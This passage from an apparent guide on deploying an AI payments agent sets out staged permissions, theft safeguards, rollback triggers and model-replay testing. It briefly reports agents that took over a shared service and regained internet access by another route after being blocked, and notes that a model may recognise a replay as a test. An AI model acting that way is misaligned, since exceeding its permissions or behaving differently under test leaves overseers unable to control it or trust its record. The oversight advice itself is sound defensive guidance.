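These numbers are minimums because the agent's mistakes may depend on an invoice's layout. If so, 60,000 payments to the same 400 suppliers would be little evidence of how the agent would handle invoices from a new one. At every stage, the agent should therefore only draft payments for the first few invoices from a new supplier or in a new layout.

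The formula also doesn't account for theft. Under it, the firm could stop checking $200,000 payments after 300,000 clean payments, which would take 15 months. But a thief would target those large payments, and checking all 40 of them each month costs only $80, so the firm should keep doing it. For the same reason, the bank's cap, the one-day delay and the rule about accounts on file apply at every stage. The agent may never change bank details or its own permissions, however good its record.

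### When the firm should go back a stage

Withdrawing permissions should be quicker than granting them. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. Restricting the agent to drafts unnecessarily costs this firm about $1,300 a day, whereas a day of theft could cost up to $3 million. Anyone on the purchasing staff should therefore be able to return the agent to drafts, but only the manager should be able to expand its permissions.

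| Event | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Repeats the rehearsal, then returns to drafts |
| The firm changes the agent's instructions, tools or type of work | Returns to drafts for everything the change affects |
| A harmful payment leaves the bank | Returns to drafts until someone outside the team agrees that the cause is understood |
| The agent tries to exceed its permissions | Stops the agent, investigates, then restarts it on drafts |
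| A safeguard fails, as when a clerk misses most of the forged test invoices | Reverses every relaxation that relied on it |
| The vendor or another customer reports a serious incident with the same model | Checks within a day whether it could happen here, and returns to drafts if nobody can tell |

A new model is the hardest of these events to handle because vendors release new models so often. If each one required three months of extra checks, the agent might never reach the last stage. The firm can shorten the checks by replaying old invoices through the new model. Staff can compare the results with the clerks' past payments, so they will notice nearly every error, which raises d in the formula from a half to almost one. The firm then needs only 30,000 clean results, or six weeks of old invoices, to justify the $40,000 limit. At the vendor's usual price of 25 cents a task, the replay costs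 $7,500.

The replay can't show how the new model responds to new suppliers or a thief's email, and the model may recognise that the replay is a test. Two weeks of live drafts, costing about $20,000, would still be sensible before the agent pays anyone. A firm that can keep the old version should do so until then, because the agencies also advise operators to be able to return to a version known to behave well.

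After an incident, the firm should find out why the agent acted as it did, as well as how it was able to. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and the responders closed the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed two days later with agents that pursued the answers just as persistently, and by 8 July some had regained internet access by another route.

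Gradual drift produces no event that would prompt a review, so the firm also needs to schedule reviews. Every exception to a precaution should expire after, say, three months unless someone renews it in writing. Twice a year, a manager from another department should watch a clerk handle a change of bank details and compare what the clerk does with the original rule. A manager who doesn't work alongside the clerk is more likely to notice that she no longer makes the required phone call.
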